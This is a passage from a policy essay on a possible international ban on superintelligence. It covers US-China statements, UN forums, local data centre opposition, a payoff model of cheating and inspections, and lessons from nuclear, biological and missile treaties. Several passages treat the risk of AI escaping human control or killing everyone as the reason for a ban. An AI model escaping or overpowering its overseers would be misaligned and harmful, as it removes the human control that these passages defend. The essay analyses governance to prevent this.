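Trump has rejected global AI regulation, but Xi has called for cooperation on AI safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). When the two met, Xi called on their countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global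 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar Chinese statements from recent years. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That year the foreign ministry also supported talks on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2026 Xi called for a worldwide framework with technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and warned that AI could escape human control.

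MIRI wants a treaty and chose these statements to show that one is possible. They are good evidence that Chinese leaders take loss of control seriously enough to discuss it in public. But none of them proposes a cap on training or offers to admit foreign inspectors. China also gives up little by talking about cooperation while it is behind. Around the time of the May summit, Washington estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the leading American ones, so a halt would take away an American lead and hurt China less. McGuire, an expert quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, doubts that China would make strong commitments on AI safety or keep them. The United States could test this by proposing a specific limit with inspections on both sides, but the present administration rejects limits of that kind.

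The United Nations has so far provided forums for discussing AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and a yearly dialogue among governments. Neither can set binding limits, and both exclude military AI. The United States could veto a binding Security Council resolution, and Stan reports that the US government has asked even the G20, a forum of large economies, not to govern AI.

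### Local refusals as a test of location rules

Towns and counties have done more than national governments to restrict where AI computing takes place. *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* (Tsui and Martin, 2026) cites figures from the research group Data Center Watch, according to which local opposition blocked or stalled 48 American data centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing on Earth costs about $37.6 billion over five years, or $12 billion without the chips. At those costs, the projects would total roughly 4 gigawatts if the $156 billion included chips and 13 gigawatts if it did not. By comparison, all the sites that Epoch AI tracks total 15.1 gigawatts.

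Yet AI computing has continued to grow quickly. Li estimates that raw capacity grew 2.6-fold in a recent year. It might have grown faster without the opposition, and we can't tell from a count of stalled projects how many companies built elsewhere.

A local refusal to host a data center reduces total computing power if sites with enough electricity are scarce, because the chips then wait in storage or the factory sells fewer of them. If chips are scarce instead, a company that loses a site in Virginia can send the same chips to Texas or Malaysia. Leicht's account of companies running out of suitable sites suggests that local opposition causes some delay, but only until the companies find electricity elsewhere.

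Orbit would be the most distant alternative. Tsui and Martin doubt that orbital data centres are feasible, but think one attraction would be avoiding local politics. SpaceX already has approval for its Starmind satellites. Based on Forethought's figures, at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, a gigawatt of data centre capacity would cost 28% more in orbit than on Earth with grid power. Companies would then save money by moving to orbit only if local opposition raised the cost of building on Earth by more than 28%. If launches were cheaper, a smaller increase would be enough to make orbit the cheaper option.

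Local campaigns against data centres are weak evidence of support for banning superintelligence. Residents object mostly to higher electricity bills, pollution, noise and falling property values, and a company can reduce many of these harms or compensate residents for them. Some objections go further, as in Tsui and Martin's example of Ypsilanti Township in Michigan, which opposed a data centre that would support nuclear research at Los Alamos. Tsui and Martin also worry that a successful campaign may move the harm to a community less able to protest. Moving a data centre spares the first town its noise, but it doesn't protect that town from a dangerous model, which threatens everyone wherever its developer trains it.

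### Incentives to join and to cheat

Suppose two rival governments have signed a ban and each must decide whether to comply or train a superintelligence in secret. The table shows how much one government values each outcome. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | No inspections, rival complies | No inspections, rival cheats | Inspections, rival complies | Inspections, rival cheats |
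|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Cheat | 5 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

Without inspections, each government does better by cheating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cheat and get a payoff of 1 each, instead of the 3 each would get if both kept to the ban.

The last two columns assume that inspectors have a 60% chance of finding a secret project before it succeeds. Discovery ends the project, and the cheat pays a penalty worth 2. Cheating on an honest rival is then worth

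0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (3 − 2) = 2.6

which is less than the 3 from complying. Complying is now also better if the rival cheats, because inspectors will probably stop the rival.

More generally, a government does better by complying when the chance of discovery is greater than

p* = G / (G + F)

where G is the extra gain from cheating successfully, here 5 − 3 = 2, and F is the penalty. With a penalty of 2, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of finding the project. With a penalty of 6 they need 25%, and with a penalty of 18 only 10%. Governments can therefore make up for imperfect inspections with harsher penalties, as long as they are willing to impose them.

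The chance of discovery also depends on how long the project takes. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it each year, they will find a ten-year project 65% of the time but a two-year project only 19% of the time. To deter the two-year project, the penalty would have to be worth more than 8.5. A project with fewer chips takes longer and is more likely to be found, which is a strong reason to limit the number of missing chips.

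The calculation changes if a government expects superintelligence to give it lasting power over its rivals. Suppose it values success at 100 instead of 5. With a 60% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be about 65 to deter it. That is more than twenty times the value of the ban, and few penalties short of war are that severe.

A government that fears losing control of a superintelligence has more reason to comply with the ban. Suppose it values success at 5 and human extinction at −100. If it expects its rival to comply, it would rather comply too, even without inspections, as long as it thinks a secret superintelligence has more than about a 2% chance of killing everyone. But if it expects the rival to cheat, fear of extinction may not be enough, because the rival's system would endanger it even if it complied. So even governments that agree about the danger would need inspections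 to reassure each other.

A country that cannot make its own AI chips has a simpler choice, because staying outside the draft treaty would put it at a greater disadvantage with each chip supplier that joined. Some countries might still prefer to stay out if they already had many chips or expected the treaty to collapse soon.

### What arms treaties have achieved

Governments have kept to some weapons bans much better than others. The table compares two treaties open to all countries with one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

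| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1970 | Since 1975 | 1988 to 2019 |
| Members | About 190 | About 190 | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia and other successor states |
| Inspections | Regular visits to declared nuclear sites | None | Visits to bases for 13 years, and inspectors stationed at one factory in each country |
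| Result | Nine countries have nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles |

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five of these countries to keep their weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb, since many also had powerful allies to protect them or found it too expensive.

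Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that both come from a small number of large, costly plants whose output inspectors can count. But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen the way computing needs have. Inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for one bomb. They can also distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring it, because reactor fuel is much less enriched, whereas the same AI chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

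An AI ban would be politically harder than the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it would require the two leading powers to give up the most, whereas the treaty places most of its demands on countries that never had nuclear weapons.

Without inspections, a government can join a ban and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. After helping to found the treaty, the Soviet government expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

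The Soviet case also suggests that whistleblowers are less reliable than treaty supporters hope. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, gave the West a detailed account when he defected in 1989, about 15 years after the programme's main organisation began work. If the organisation employed 30,000 people on average, that is one such informer in 450,000 person-years. Many employees did not know the work's real purpose, and the Soviet Union severely restricted foreign travel. Even so, an authoritarian state running a secret AI project could expect far fewer leaks than the earlier assumption that each person has a 2% chance of leaking each year.

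In AI research, as in biology, a small group can do useful work in an ordinary building, and most of that work is legitimate. Large training runs are easier to detect than germs because they need chips and power. A ban would lose this advantage if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on a few servers.

The missile treaty is the closest model for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Under it, two hostile governments let each other's inspectors live beside a missile factory and check what came out, much as the draft treaty would monitor chip factories. But when the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014, argument and pressure failed to resolve the dispute, and the United States withdrew five years later. Training a dangerous model could become far cheaper in five years, so a ban on superintelligence would need to deal with violations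 within weeks or months.

The draft treaty's short-notice inspections are modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another. In its first 25 years no member did so, despite serious accusations of cheating. A government that demands an inspection may reveal what its spies know, and it looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. Routine visits to every large site would avoid these problems because no government would have to accuse another.

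### Countries outside the agreement

A country that never joined the ban could train a superintelligence without breaking a promise, but the danger to everyone else would be the same as if a member had trained it. The members could respond by refusing to sell the country chips, imposing sanctions or using force.

Refusing to sell chips is the easiest of these to start. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump and Xi still met and discussed tariff cuts. But withholding chips gives a country with its own chip industry a stronger reason to expand it. Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could legally buy, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. A coalition that relied on withholding chips would have to use those years to persuade China to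 join.

Sanctions also harm the economies of the countries that impose them. China controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors and electronics, and could withhold them in retaliation. Each member of a coalition would prefer the others to bear such losses, so some governments would grant exceptions when companies pressed for them. Bans that don't depend on a coalition can also be short-lived. The United States lifted its own ban on selling H20 chips to China within three months.

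Sanctions also do not reliably stop a government that thinks its survival is at stake. The UN Security Council first imposed them on North Korea over its weapons programme in 2006, and the country had carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017. A rich country with many customers for its data centres would have more to lose from sanctions than North Korea, which was poor and isolated, but it would also have more money to help it endure them.

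Force is quicker, but its effects may not last. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. In November, Trump was still telling Xi that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon, and the United States and China both wanted to restore normal oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. The attacks may have delayed Iran's nuclear work, but they had not settled whether Iran would get a weapon, and the war disrupted trade for countries that took no part in it.

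A nuclear-armed country could do far more damage in retaliation. Suppose each strike on its chips set the country back three years, the middle of the range in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, and had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. Maintaining a ban by force for 30 years would then take ten strikes, with about a 40% chance that at least one would start a nuclear war. But a country that depends on imported chips could not rebuild if suppliers refused to sell to it, so a single attack might be enough.
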